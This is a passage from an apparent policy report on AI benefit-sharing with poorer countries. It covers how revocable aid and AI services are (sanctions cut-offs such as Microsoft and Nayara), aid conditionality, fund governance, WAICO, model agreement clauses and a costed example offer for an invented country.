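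Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* reported that Nayara moved its communications to Rediff, an Indian provider. Nayara also sued Microsoft in Delhi, and the court notified Microsoft of the case on 28 July. Microsoft restored the services two days later, before any hearing, according to WorldECR (2025). Nayara's other problems continued. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) reports that the company had to cut production because it lacked storage and shipowners wanted to end their contracts.

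European sanctions reached Nayara, an Indian company, through its American supplier, Microsoft, and paying in advance did not protect it. Nayara could sue in India because Microsoft does business there. A small country's courts may have less influence over a company that could easily leave.

Other customers have had anything from no warning to a few weeks:

| Case | What the company did | What happened next |
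|---|---|---|
| Venezuela, 2019 | Adobe announced that it would close all accounts in three weeks to comply with US sanctions | Adobe obtained a US licence and kept the accounts open |
| Iran, 2019 | GitHub, a site where programmers store code, restricted accounts without warning | GitHub obtained a US licence and restored service in 2021 |
| China, 2024 | OpenAI gave developers about two weeks' notice that it would block access to its models | Chinese AI companies offered them free or cheap use of their own models |
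| International Criminal Court, 2025 | The prosecutor reportedly lost his Microsoft email account after US sanctions; Microsoft denied suspending services to the court | The court decided to switch to open-source office software from Germany |
| Israeli military, 2025 | Microsoft disabled some services after reports that a unit stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on its servers | The unit had reportedly already moved the data |

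The Israeli case shows why a giver may want to keep the power to suspend access. If a ministry used donated AI to spy on the public, many of the country's citizens would want the provider to stop it.

### Policy shaped by fear

Dennis and colleagues list coercion among the main problems of AI benefit sharing, warning that a powerful state could use a benefit to push a weaker one into policies against its interests. In the best-known example from aid, Yemen voted in the UN Security Council in 1990 against authorising war with Iraq. An American diplomat told Yemen's ambassador that it would be the most expensive vote he ever cast, and the United States soon stopped about $70 million in aid.

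Givers use aid to reward recipients as well as to punish them. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a country rises by 59% on average while it has a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. The United States evidently considers those countries' votes worth paying for, though this doesn't prove that the money changes them.

A government under such pressure may admit it. ProPublica reported that when Kenyans sued over the American health agreement, their government argued in court that it had a duty to provide the highest attainable standard of health and could not do so alone. When a government does not admit the pressure, researchers could look for it by comparing what a ministry planned before a transfer came up for renewal with what it did afterwards. In AI, relevant decisions include whether to tax the provider, investigate its products or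 buy from its rivals.

### How fast each transfer can disappear

The table starts with the transfers that a giver can withdraw fastest.

| Transfer | Time to withdraw it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model | Minutes, if the provider blocks the account | Local software and saved data, which can work with another model |
| Compute | Hours for cloud time; years for chips in the country, as parts and updates run out | Nothing from cloud time; ageing machines at home |
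| Cash | Days or weeks until a payment fails to arrive | Whatever earlier payments bought |
| Endowment | One day if a foreign government freezes it; otherwise the giver usually can't take it back | The capital, though the country may be unable to use it |
| Open-weight model | The giver can't withdraw the copy, only new versions and money to run it | A working model that gradually becomes outdated |
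| Skills | The giver can't withdraw them, but trained people may emigrate over several years | The knowledge of those who stay |

An endowment ranks below cash because freezing it takes an exceptional legal act, whereas a donor can stop paying cash by doing nothing.

The harm from losing support depends on how long the support takes to replace, as well as on how quickly it stops. A provider can cut off access to a closed model in a minute, but a well-designed service may be running on another model by the next day. American money for HIV clinics took weeks to stop, but a ministry may need years to hire as many health workers as that money paid for. A useful measure is the unprotected time, which is the time needed to find a replacement minus the notice period and the time that reserves can cover.

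Suppose a farm advice service needs 60 days to test a replacement AI model in every local language. If the provider withdraws the current model with 30 days' notice and the service has no backup, farmers go without advice for 30 days. Either 60 days' notice or a backup model that the team had already tested would prevent the gap.

### What protection costs

**Notice periods** reduce the giver's flexibility. A giver that promises a year's notice on a $10 million-a-year programme can't use that money for anything else until the year is over. The OECD advises donors to phase their exits and coordinate them with recipients and other donors. But many parliaments approve aid one year at a time, so a minister's promise may be worthless after an election.

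Sanctions can also override a company's promise to give notice. A contract can still require the provider to apply for a licence to continue service, as Adobe and GitHub did, and to return the customer's data in a usable format as far as the law allows.

**Payment in advance** makes a notice period credible. The giver could deposit one year's $10 million with a trustee, who releases it each quarter. The deposit should be in a country unlikely to freeze it. If the giver borrows the money at 5% and the deposit earns 4%, the arrangement costs $100,000 a year. The giver also loses a way to respond quickly to theft, so the trustee needs clear rules on when to stop paying. Advance payment works less well for services, as Nayara discovered, because the provider can keep the money and still suspend the account.

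Reserves reduce what a country can spend now. If it sets aside 10% of a $10 million yearly transfer, it has $1 million less for services each year and needs five years to save the equivalent of six months of transfers. A reserve of medicines or computing hours can work too, but medicines expire and the computing provider may suspend the account that holds the hours. Finance ministers will be tempted to spend any cash reserve in a bad year, as they are with national oil funds.

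**Several suppliers** protect a country only if they are unlikely to all stop at once. All five leading donors cut aid in 2025, and a US sanctions order would bind Microsoft, Google and Amazon. A backup supplier should therefore be under a different country's law. If the farm advice service with a million users spent $50,000 a year testing a second model, that would add about 7% to its annual token bill of $730,000. Splitting its purchases also gives the country less bargaining power over price.

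A ministry can save a **local copy** of its data every night, along with an open-weight model and the software it needs, for very little money. But keeping a rack of 72 chips ready to run that model costs about $2.1 million a year, nearly three times the token bill. That makes sense if several services share the rack or if an interruption would endanger lives. Otherwise the ministry can keep the copy and arrange in advance to rent machines elsewhere. Staff still need to practise the switch, because an untested backup may not work.

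**A planned rise in the recipient's own share** of the cost is the only one of these measures that can eventually end budget dependence. Whether the recipient can afford it depends on the size of the programme. Suppose a government collects $2 billion a year and its revenue grows by 5%, or $100 million. If it takes on another tenth of the cost of a $10 million programme each year, it spends an extra $1 million, or 1% of the new revenue. For a $400 million programme, the same schedule uses 40% of the new revenue, leaving less for other needs such as teachers and roads.

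Gavi requires countries to pay more for their vaccines as they get richer, and nearly 20 have taken over the full cost. Some need longer than planned to do so, and Gavi has given Nigeria until 2028. ProPublica's reporters concluded that many countries would probably struggle to pay for the spending increases in the State Department's health agreements, though the department told them the increases were realistic. An AI agreement could instead automatically slow the increases in a recipient's share whenever that country's revenue grows less than expected.

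### The price of refusing

Governments can worry too much about dependence. American health aid saved an estimated 170,000 lives a year in Uganda, according to ProPublica. Zimbabwe lost its American health programmes when it refused new terms for them. Similarly, a country that waits until it can build its own AI models may go without useful services for years.

Rich countries depend on foreign suppliers too. Much of the world relies on Taiwan for advanced chips, and in 2021 Germany got more than half of its imported gas from Russia. When Russia stopped deliveries through the main pipeline in 2022, Germany bought gas elsewhere at very high prices and opened its first terminal for liquefied gas that December. Germany coped because it could pay for a substitute, which poor countries often can't do.

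The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that trade gives a country power over its partner when ending the trade would hurt the partner much more than the country itself. A large AI company would lose little if it lost a poor country's business, while that country's clinics might depend on the company's model every day. The recipient can reduce this imbalance by making the service easier to replace or by supplying something the company needs.

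A government can also compare the likely benefit of a service with the damage if it ended suddenly. Suppose a service is worth $10 million a year to its users, and losing it without notice would cause $15 million of disruption. The country comes out ahead if the service lasts more than 18 months. Refusing makes sense if the government expects the service to end sooner, or if accepting it would destroy something that is hard to rebuild. For example, if an agriculture ministry dismisses its field advisers when a farming chatbot arrives, farmers could have neither if the chatbot is withdrawn. Keeping a smaller team of advisers would cost more, but they could also check the chatbot's answers.

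## Conditions, votes and the right to refuse

Notice periods and backup suppliers limit the damage if a giver withdraws. The agreement sets what each side can demand while the arrangement lasts. Aid donors have attached conditions to their money for decades, and recipients have often signed and then ignored them.

### Why governments broke conditions they had accepted

In the 1980s the World Bank began lending to indebted governments that promised to change their policies, for example by cutting subsidies or selling state companies. Paul Mosley, Jane Harrigan and John Toye studied nine borrowers in *Aid and Power* (1991) and found that these governments met only a little over half of the conditions. According to the economist Paul Collier, Kenya promised the World Bank the same agricultural reform four times in 15 years in return for aid, and reversed it each time after the money arrived.

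Donors rarely punished governments for breaking their promises. The economist Jakob Svensson found in 2003 that how well a government kept its promises hardly affected how much of the aid it received. Aid officials have a budget to spend by the end of the year, and stopping a loan hurts people who broke no promise. Governments knew this, so the threat to stop paying had little effect.

In 2000 Jakob Svensson and David Dollar examined more than 200 of the World Bank's reform programmes. Elected governments completed them more often, and long-serving leaders less often. The number of conditions and the effort by Bank staff made no measurable difference. A condition may help a finance minister win cabinet support for a reform the minister already wants, but it can't make an unwilling government want one.

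A giver who thinks a country needs a data protection regulator should look for a government that has already started to set one up. A government that passes a data protection law only to get free computing power may never hire anyone to enforce it. Conditions are also hard to enforce once the recipient no longer needs the giver, as Chad showed when it loosened the controls on its oil money.

### What "ownership" promised

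Donors and recipients tried to fix this in the Paris Declaration of 2005, which more than 100 governments and organisations endorsed. Its first principle, ownership, is that recipients lead their own development policy. Donors promised to base their conditions on recipients' national strategies whenever possible, and to send more money through recipients' own budget and purchasing systems.

The OECD checked the results in 2011 and found that donors and recipients had met only one of the 13 targets for 2010, on coordinating technical assistance. Only 37% of the recipients assessed had a development strategy good enough to count as ownership, against a target of 75%. Many recipients had improved their financial systems, but donors did not consistently make more use of those systems. A second monitoring report in 2019 found a similar pattern. Governments planned better, but donors' projects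 followed those plans less closely than before.

The word "ownership" caused some of the trouble because it has two meanings. Lindsay Whitfield, who edited *The Politics of Aid* (2009), distinguished control over policy from commitment to policies that donors prefer. In the weaker sense, a government "owns" a programme if it agrees enthusiastically with the donor. Someone judging an AI agreement can compare the first draft with the final text. If the recipient changed nothing that the giver cared about, it probably controlled very little.

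### Paying before, after or without conditions

| Design | Main attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions before payment | The giver can check a law or a budget before it pays | The government can reverse the change afterwards |
| Payment for measured results | The government chooses its own methods | It has to find money first, and may inflate the figures |
| No policy conditions | The government can plan and sign quickly | The giver has little influence over misuse |

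Payment for results has worked in some places. In El Salvador, preventive health care grew about twice as much in municipalities where donors tied part of their aid to results as in those with ordinary aid. The municipalities were not randomly assigned, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

The measurements need independent checks. Gavi used to pay governments $20 for each additional child they immunised. In 2008, Stephen Lim and colleagues compared the official figures with household surveys. Governments' reports implied 13.9 million additional children, but the surveys supported only 7.4 million. An AI company that pays per pupil taught or farmer advised would create the same temptation to overreport.

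Donors can break this kind of deal too. In 2010 Norway promised Indonesia up to $1 billion for reducing deforestation. Indonesia ended the agreement in 2021, complaining that Norway had not paid the first $56 million it owed for results. The two governments signed a new agreement a year later.

China is the best-known donor that sets few policy conditions, although it expects recipients not to recognise Taiwan and often requires them to hire Chinese contractors. Axel Dreher and colleagues found that Chinese development projects raised recipients' growth in the short run. But Ann-Sofie Isaksson and Andreas Kotsadam found more local corruption around Chinese project sites in Africa, and no such pattern around the World Bank's. Donors that drop policy conditions therefore still have reason to audit their projects.

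Fixing part of the payment and tying the rest to results is often safest. Suppose a farm advice programme can earn $10 million a year. If all of it depends on results and the service reaches half its target, the government gets $5 million and may have to dismiss staff. If only 30% depends on results, the government gets $8.5 million. It loses $1.5 million for falling short but can still pay its team while it finds out what went wrong.

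### Who votes and who hosts

A shared fund has to make many decisions that no agreement can list in advance, so recipients need a say in them. The ozone fund does this by giving rich and poor countries equal votes. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria also gives seats to citizens' groups. Ten of its board's 20 voting members represent donor governments, companies and foundations, and the other ten represent recipient governments, non-governmental organisations and people affected by the diseases. If the board can't reach consensus, a decision needs the votes of two-thirds of each group, so four members of either group can block it when everyone attends.

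In each country, a committee that includes officials, charities and patients prepares the request for money. This helps groups that the government might overlook, such as drug users with HIV. It also means a ministry can't decide alone, which some ministers dislike.

Equal votes don't oblige donors to pay. In 2025 the Global Fund cut $1.43 billion from grants it had already approved because it could no longer count on donors' money.

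**The Adaptation Fund**, which pays for protection against climate change, gives developing countries most of its 16 board seats. Donors had a weak claim to control it at first, because much of its early income came from a 2% levy on carbon credits. It also pioneered direct access, which lets a national body apply for money and run the project itself, without going through a UN agency or development bank. Senegal's Centre de Suivi Écologique became the first such body in 2010 and managed about $8.6 million to protect coastal towns from erosion.

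A national body first has to prove to the Adaptation Fund that it can keep accounts, buy fairly and investigate fraud. This can take years, and countries with the weakest institutions wait longest. The Fund later introduced a simpler check for small organisations that handle small sums. An AI fund could use a similar check for a university team that needs a few hundred thousand dollars, and require the full one before paying for a data centre.

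**The loss and damage fund** for climate disasters nearly failed over the choice of a host. Rich countries wanted the World Bank, which already had staff, accounts and legal immunities. Developing countries objected that rich countries dominate the Bank. The United States alone has about 16% of the votes in the Bank's main lending arm, and the US nominee has always become the Bank's president. Developing countries also feared high fees, slow decisions and a preference for loans.

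In November 2023 the two sides agreed that the World Bank would host the fund for four years, on several conditions. The fund's own board chooses its director and sets the rules on who can get money. Countries outside the Bank, such as Cuba, can apply. Where the fund's rules conflict with the Bank's, the fund's rules apply. Developing countries have 14 of the 26 board seats. A vote needs a four-fifths majority, so any six members can block a decision, and developing countries need votes from other members to pass one.

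Countries that give more money may ask for more votes in return. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* describes several bodies with weighted voting. At ITER, an international project to develop fusion power, the European Union has 45% of the votes and no other member has more than 10%, though many decisions need unanimity. The United States could have built a communications satellite system alone in the 1960s, but it accepted less control in Intelsat for the prestige of an international organisation. The Seabed Authority, which lacks weighted voting, failed to win over the United States.

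A member's status can also depend on how much it contributes. The founding agreement of the Global Green Growth Institute, an intergovernmental body in Seoul, makes a country a "contributing member" if it gives at least $15 million in core funding over three years, or $10 million over the first two. All other members are "participating members". Few low-income countries could afford these contributions, so an AI fund with a similar threshold would need to reserve enough board seats for countries below it.

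A reasonable way to divide control of an AI fund would be to let recipients decide which services to support and give both donors and recipients a veto over rule changes. Donors would keep the right to commission audits and decide how much to contribute. Recipients would then have real control over the money they receive, though they couldn't require donors to provide it.

### Benefits in return for safety commitments

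Some proposals would give countries AI benefits in return for promises about AI safety. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a coalition led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate advanced AI at home, stop dangerous capabilities from spreading and share benefits with countries that accept the same duties. O'Keefe models the plan on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, in which the United States offered to promote peaceful uses of nuclear technology while limiting its dangers.

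*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on the same bargain, suggests that the United States could give allies monitored access to its unreleased models. In exchange, the allies would act at home to stop weaponised AI systems from spreading. The United States could offer models one to three generations behind its best, or narrow models for uses such as health care.

Countries that share AI gains and countries that receive them could both need each other's cooperation on safety. An attacker can steal a model in one country, run it in another and disable a hospital in a third. A government that imposes safety rules alone may also lose investment to a neighbour without them, and shared benefits could make up for that loss. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons similarly agree not to acquire them and get help with peaceful nuclear technology in return. Nearly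 every country has joined, although alliances and fear of neighbours may have mattered more than the help.

What a country will want in return for accepting conditions depends on what it gives up. *Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power much as it was, from power-sharing, which changes it. Malawi has no leading AI developer, so it would give up little by promising not to build the most dangerous models. China would give up so much that money or monitored access would probably not persuade it to make the same promise, because the United States could later break its word and keep control of the technology.

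Poorer countries face a version of this problem too, because a provider can cut off a hosted model at any time. That power helps the provider enforce the bargain but makes its own promise less believable. *Sharing the AI Windfall* recommends small, reversible steps and deposits that a side loses if it breaks the agreement. For instance, the recipient could tighten its controls on reselling chips after the giver has placed a year's computing hours with a trustee. If the hours stop, the recipient can relax the controls. According to the essay, even these measures may fail if AI eventually makes one country strong enough to break promises with little consequence.

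Critics object that poor countries can't freely refuse. One test is what happens to a country that declines. If it only goes without the new benefit, the giver has made an offer. But if the giver also cuts health aid the country already had, the offer contains a threat, and the country's signature is weak evidence that the terms are fair.

Another objection is that safety can become a reason to keep others behind. The American chip rule of January 2025, which Washington later dropped, would have sorted the world into three groups for access to advanced chips and model weights, with almost no restrictions for a small set of close allies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), an American think tank, later advised Washington to attach safeguards to data centres in the Gulf, partly to ensure that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia did not overtake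 the United States in computing power. Making a Gulf data centre perfectly secure against theft might not satisfy that aim.

Civil society groups in poorer countries distrust the emerging AI order. In their *Joint statement* of July 2026, the Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance argue that it lacks legitimacy because people in the South supply labour, minerals, land and energy but have no say in how the technology develops. They call for publicly owned computing power and for richer countries to take on heavier duties. Wiaterek and Snoeij similarly warn that a benefit-sharing policy designed around American interests could concentrate power further.

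These objections apply more to some safety conditions than to others. The table lists some conditions that a giver could defend, each with signs that the giver is using it for another purpose.

| Condition | Danger it reduces | Sign of gatekeeping |
|---|---|---|
| Guard donated chips and report thefts | Criminals or hostile states get computing power | The giver also caps how many chips the country may buy elsewhere |
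| Test models before clinics or schools use them | Harmful errors | Only the giver's own models can qualify |
| Stop the resale of chips to banned buyers | Dangerous capabilities spread | The country must remove all of a rival's equipment |
| Restrict models that can help with hacking or biological weapons | Serious attacks | The giver's own companies face no such limits |

A condition is easier to accept if the giver follows it too and an independent panel decides whether anyone has broken it. The IAEA judges compliance at nuclear sites, but no equivalent body yet has authority to inspect AI systems.

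### China's organisation and the value of a second offer

Recipients can also look to China. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. WAICO is independent of the UN, though the UN Secretary-General attended the ceremony. In November, China became the first member to ratify the agreement, and by then WAICO had 38 founding members, according to Cao and Sun's report for the state news agency Xinhua, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026).

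Under the agreement, a Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat in Shanghai carries them out. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists WAICO's priorities as building AI capacity, matching countries' needs with suppliers and supporting the UN's work on AI. Any state can join. China has promised training, regional cooperation centres and an AI-based weather warning system.

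Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies, said in the institute's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that little was known about the funding of the organisation (WAICO) or how it would work. It seemed to her mostly to group together what China was already doing with individual countries. She also thought China might look like the steadier partner, because American rules on foreign access to AI models had changed quickly. Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 warned in the same collection that WAICO could spread China's model of state control over information.

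Countries can join WAICO without choosing a side. Cameroon, Kenya, Mozambique, Tanzania and Zambia joined and also signed health agreements with the United States. Pakistan's Ishaq Dar signed in Shanghai two months before warning the UN about gatekeeping. India stayed out, as Outlook Business noted. The membership list fits an observation Basu (2026) made before the signing, in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, that developing countries used Chinese products selectively without accepting Beijing's whole vision and were willing to work with several powers at once.

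The United States is gathering partners too. Israel and Qatar joined an American-led AI framework within 48 hours of each other in January 2026, according to the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026). In September, G20 ministers issued a joint statement on emerging technologies. A Washington Examiner commentary, *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), presented the statement as the start of an American answer to WAICO, though China was among the countries that agreed to it.

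A rival offer strengthens the recipient's bargaining position even if the recipient never accepts it. Suppose an American package is worth $30 million to a country with no alternative. The government might accept conditions that cost it almost $30 million. If a Chinese offer would leave the country $20 million better off, the government would prefer that offer once the American conditions cost more than $10 million.

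Competition between donors can reduce the conditions attached to aid. Diego Hernandez studied World Bank loans to African countries between 1980 and 2013 and found about 15% fewer conditions for each percentage-point increase in Chinese aid. But competition can also weaken conditions that citizens would welcome. Thad Dunning found that Western aid to Africa was associated with more democracy only after the Cold War, when donors no longer feared losing allies to the Soviet Union. A government could likewise avoid testing AI systems in its hospitals by turning to a donor that doesn't require tests. The United States and China can prevent this by requiring the same short list of safeguards and competing on everything else.

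Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India, which they describe as OpenAI's second-largest market, could use its market size to demand better terms and set a precedent for smaller countries. A recipient should refuse any clause that bans it from dealing with other givers, even when the rest of the offer is generous, because the ban would destroy its bargaining power at the next renewal.

### Model clauses

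The clauses below are in plain language so that a member of parliament can judge them. Lawyers would need to adapt them to each country, and the time periods are suggestions.

- **Purpose.** The giver provides the stated money, computing hours or model access for the stated service. The country decides how to run the service. This document contains every condition. Neither side may use the agreement to demand minerals, diplomatic votes or exclusive use of one country's technology.
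- **Data.** The country controls the records that people and public bodies enter. The provider may use them only to run the service, and deletes its copies within 30 days after the agreement ends. It may train a model on them only under a separate published agreement that states what the country receives.
- **Audit.** Both sides choose an independent auditor, who checks spending, use and results every year. The country's own auditor general may see the same evidence. If the auditor finds theft, the giver stops paying the body responsible and sends money for essential services through another one.
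- **Disputes.** The two sides have 60 days to settle a complaint. After that, a panel of three decides. Each side picks one member, and those two pick a chair from a third country. Payments and services continue meanwhile. The provider may block a particular use that threatens serious harm, but must give the panel its reasons within two days.
- **Publication.** Both governments publish the full text, with all annexes and side letters, at least 60 days before they sign. A promise that they have not published binds nobody.
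- **Parliamentary approval.** The agreement takes effect only after the country's parliament has approved it and the government has completed any public consultation that its constitution requires. Parliament may reject one part, such as data sharing, and ask the giver to continue with the rest.
- **Exit.** The country may leave with 90 days' notice and owes nothing for benefits it has already used. The giver must give 12 months' notice and keep enough money with a trustee to cover that period. If the country refuses or leaves, the giver may not reduce other aid in response.

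The clauses on publication and parliamentary approval delay agreements. In 2017 Nepal signed an agreement for a $500 million American grant for power lines and roads. Critics objected to a clause that put the agreement above conflicting Nepali laws, and some feared that it served American military aims. Parliament approved it only in February 2022, with a declaration that Nepal's constitution came first. Approval took more than four years, but the argument happened before construction rather than in court afterwards. Zambia's revised health agreement also took longer than the government had planned, but it gave the country better terms.

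International arbitration often costs each side millions of dollars, so a recipient country would have little to gain from starting a case over a $2 million programme. The giver could instead pay for a small standing panel that decides disputes on written evidence within three months. If an AI company provides the service, it should also sign the disputes clause, because its government's promise may not bind it.

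Givers will resist the exit clause most. Its ban on retaliation is hard to enforce, because a giver that wants to punish a refusal can always find another reason for a cut. The trustee's deposit is the part a recipient can rely on. If negotiators have to concede something, they should give up the ban before the deposit.

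## Building an offer for one country, with numbers

The model clauses leave blank how much the giver transfers and in what form. Most economists would start with money. VoxEU's *Why In-Kind Benefits?* explains that, in standard theory, people are at least as well off with cash as with goods of equal cost, and often better off. They can buy the goods or something they value more.

### Why economists start from cash

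Suppose a family spends $15 a month on rice and a programme gives it rice worth $10. The family can buy $10 less rice and spend the money on something else, so the gift is as good as cash. If the family normally buys only $4 of rice, it gets $6 more rice than it would have chosen, and it loses part of the gift's value unless it can resell the extra. A country that receives more computing time than it can use has the same problem.

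The closest test of computing credits may be a Kenyan experiment with electricity. *Money or Power* (Berkouwer, Biscaye and colleagues, 2023) studied about 2,000 people with prepaid meters and let some of them choose between electricity credit and mobile money. The credit worked on only one meter, and nobody could resell it. When the two were worth the same, 95% of urban and 87% of rural respondents chose money. When the credit was worth about 40% more, 82% and 64% still chose money.

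In urban Ghana, where fewer people use mobile money and most buy electricity in person, households on average preferred electricity credit to cash. The appeal of cash evidently depends on how easily people can spend it. In Kenya, electricity credit raised electricity use, while cash did not. If a giver only wants more people to use AI, credits might therefore work better than cash, even if recipients would rather have cash.

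Cash is also usually cheaper to deliver. Gadenne and Singhal (2025), in *The Form of Transfers*, cite a comparison of four trials in which goods cost two to four times as much to deliver as cash. But Indonesia's rice programme spent only 4% of its budget on administration, so goods aren't always expensive to deliver.

Goods can also cost too much in the first place. Tied aid, which the recipient must spend on the donor country's suppliers, can raise a project's cost by as much as 15% to 30%, according to the OECD's *DAC Recommendation on Untying Official Development Assistance* (2001). At a 30% markup, $400 million buys what $308 million would buy on the open market.

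### When goods are worth more than money

Some goods are not for sale to the people who need them. A household can't buy a speech data set in its own language, and a government may be unable to buy chips that another country restricts. A giver may also get a lower price than the recipient could. Shapiro (2019), in *The impact of recipient choice on aid effectiveness*, asked Kenyans how much cash they would accept instead of farm advice, subsidised farm supplies or poultry. Some valued the goods well above their cost, perhaps because they could not buy them as cheaply themselves. Six months later, however, people who got cash were doing about as well as those who got the goods, and they felt more autonomous and respected.

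Payment in goods also protects people from rising prices. Hirvonen and Hoddinott (2020) found in *Beneficiary views on cash and in-kind payments* that most participants in Ethiopia's safety net said they wanted some or all of their payment in food, and that more did so when food prices rose. A promise of a fixed number of chip-hours offers similar protection.

Transfers can also change local prices. *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers* (Cunha, De Giorgi and Jayachandran, 2019) studied about 200 Mexican villages that the government had randomly assigned to receive cash, monthly boxes of food, or nothing. The boxes lowered the prices of the foods they contained by about 4%, because demand at village shops fell. Cash barely changed prices on average.

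The effect was larger in poor, remote villages with few competing shops. Giving food instead of cash there saved shoppers an extra amount worth about 14% of the transfer, though this estimate is imprecise and the lower prices hurt local food producers. This argument for giving goods instead of cash is weak for AI chips and models, because they sell at world prices that one small country can't affect. The harm to producers is more relevant to AI, because a free foreign chatbot can take customers from local start-ups.

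The last exception depends on what the giver is willing to give. *Transfers in Cash and In Kind* (Currie and Gahvari, 2008) concludes that the main explanations for in-kind programmes are paternalism and givers' concern about what recipients consume. An AI company may be willing to donate model access worth far more than any cheque it would write. The recipient then has to compare a large gift of access with a small gift of cash.

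### $400 million a year in five forms

Country A is an invented country with 20 million people and an annual output of $20 billion, or $1,000 per person. A giver offers it $400 million a year for ten years.

As budget support, the offer equals 2% of output. If the government collects $2 billion a year in revenue, the offer adds a fifth to that. If revenue grows by 5% a year, it will reach about $3.3 billion by the end of the decade, and when the transfer ends, the budget will have a gap equal to 12% of revenue.

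If the offer were paid as cash to everyone, each person would get $20 a year, or $100 for a household of five. That is probably too little to change children's health. *Cash versus Kind* (McIntosh and Zeitlin, 2023) compared a child nutrition programme in Rwanda with cash. Neither the programme nor a payment of equal cost, $124 per household, improved the main child outcomes within a year. A payment about four times as large did improve children's growth and reduced child deaths, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Evidence at Your Fingertips Cash Transfer Modality* (2024). Country A could instead pay $1,000 each to 400,000 households a year, before delivery costs, so that all 4 million households would get the money once during the decade.

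To turn the payments into an endowment, the giver first calculates their present value. At an interest rate of 4%, this is $400 million × (1 − 1.04⁻¹⁰) ÷ 0.04, or about $3.24 billion. A fund of that size with a 3% spending rule pays about $97 million in its first year. That is less than $5 per person, but the payments can continue indefinitely and rise with prices.

If the $400 million is given as compute, it buys 80 million chip-hours at the earlier price of $5 an hour. Suppose Country A has 500 people who can put AI chips to work, and each uses one chip for 2,000 hours a year. Together they need 1 million chip-hours a year, worth $5 million. The country would need 40,000 such people to use the whole gift in a year.

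The negotiators should also check which hourly price the giver uses to value the computing time it offers. In mid-October 2026, providers advertised NVIDIA's older H100 chips at a median of $3.53 an hour, while an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A voucher worth $10 million at the advertised price is worth about $7.8 million at the transaction price.

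The money buys $20 monthly model subscriptions for about 1.7 million people, 8% of the population. Paying by use covers more people for less money. If 37% of Country A's people are online, as in sub-Saharan Africa in 2023, and each asks a model one question a day, at 2,000 tokens per exchange, they use 5.4 trillion tokens a year. That costs $5.4 million at $1 per million tokens, or $54 million at $10.

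About 26% of Africans own a phone but don't use the internet, according to figures cited by the Center for Global Development. Reaching them by text message can cost far more than running the model. At that share, Country A has 5.2 million such people, and the tokens for each to ask one question a day cost $3.8 million a year at the lower price. If each exchange takes three text messages at an assumed 1 cent each, the messages cost $57 million a year. A government could help these people more by negotiating cheaper messages than by asking for more free tokens.

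The table compares the five forms. It values goods at the market price of the amount Country A would use. It also assumes that 7.5% of budget support leaks abroad, as in the study of World Bank payments, and that delivering cash to individuals costs 10%.

| Form | Value to the recipient | Cost to the giver | Speed | Who controls the use | Revocability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget support | $370 million a year for ten years | $400 million a year | Weeks after approval | The government | High for future payments |
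| Cash per person | $360 million a year for ten years | $400 million a year | Months or longer, to register people | Households | High for future payments |
| Endowment | $97 million a year, rising with prices | $3.24 billion at the start | A year or more, to pass a law and appoint a board | The government, within the spending rule | Low, unless a foreign state freezes it |
| Compute | $5 million a year | $184 million to $400 million a year | Days for spare cloud capacity, a year or more for new chips | Local users, on the provider's terms | High for cloud time, low for chips in the country |
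| Model access | $5 million to $54 million a year | Up to $400 million a year, less if the provider has spare capacity | Days for accounts, months for local services | Mostly the provider | Very high |

The lower cost of compute applies to a large cloud company with idle machines, but these were scarce in 2026. *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (2026), a story on the Chinese financial news site 中财网, reported in June that all on-demand capacity had sold out and that buyers of 1,000 chips faced a wait of 12 to 15 months.

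A farmer may gain far more from a good answer than the tokens cost. In the Indian state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts led to net savings of up to $560 for some farmers, according to the World Bank. That is a good reason to pay for all the answers people will use, but not to spend $400 million on tokens when $5 million or $54 million would cover those answers.

### A mix for Country A

A sensible offer therefore consists mostly of money, with a small AI programme that the country can use from the start. One possible split has four parts:

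- **$190 million for cash around childbirth.** If the country has 700,000 births a year, $500 for each birth in the poorer half of its districts costs $175 million. Delivery takes the other $15 million.
- **$132 million for the government's budget.** This is under 7% of the government's own revenue, so it would be easier to replace than the full $400 million.
- **$60 million for an endowment.** If the fund earns 5% and prices rise by 2%, it will hold about $755 million after ten years. A 3% rule then yields $18.6 million a year in today's money.
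- **$18 million for AI.** This pays for one rack of 72 chips ($2.1 million), half a million rented chip-hours ($2.5 million), tokens for everyone online ($5.4 million), four language and testing teams ($1.9 million), and the staff, recordings and training that local services need ($6.1 million).

The endowment is sized to keep the AI programme going when the yearly payments end. The cash programme has no endowment, so the government would need to take it over gradually or announce from the start that it will last ten years.

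An AI share of less than 5% can be reasonable in a scheme to share AI gains, because those gains include profits, and a poor country may have better uses for its part of them than more AI. Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, said that developing economies "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit from AI, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance* (2026).

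### The same sum in a better equipped country

The United Nations sorts countries into five tiers of AI maturity:

- **Tier 0, "AI nascent":** unreliable power and internet, few experts and usually no national AI strategy.
- **Tier 1, "AI experimenters":** basic computing power in universities or ministries, and early trials in fields such as health.
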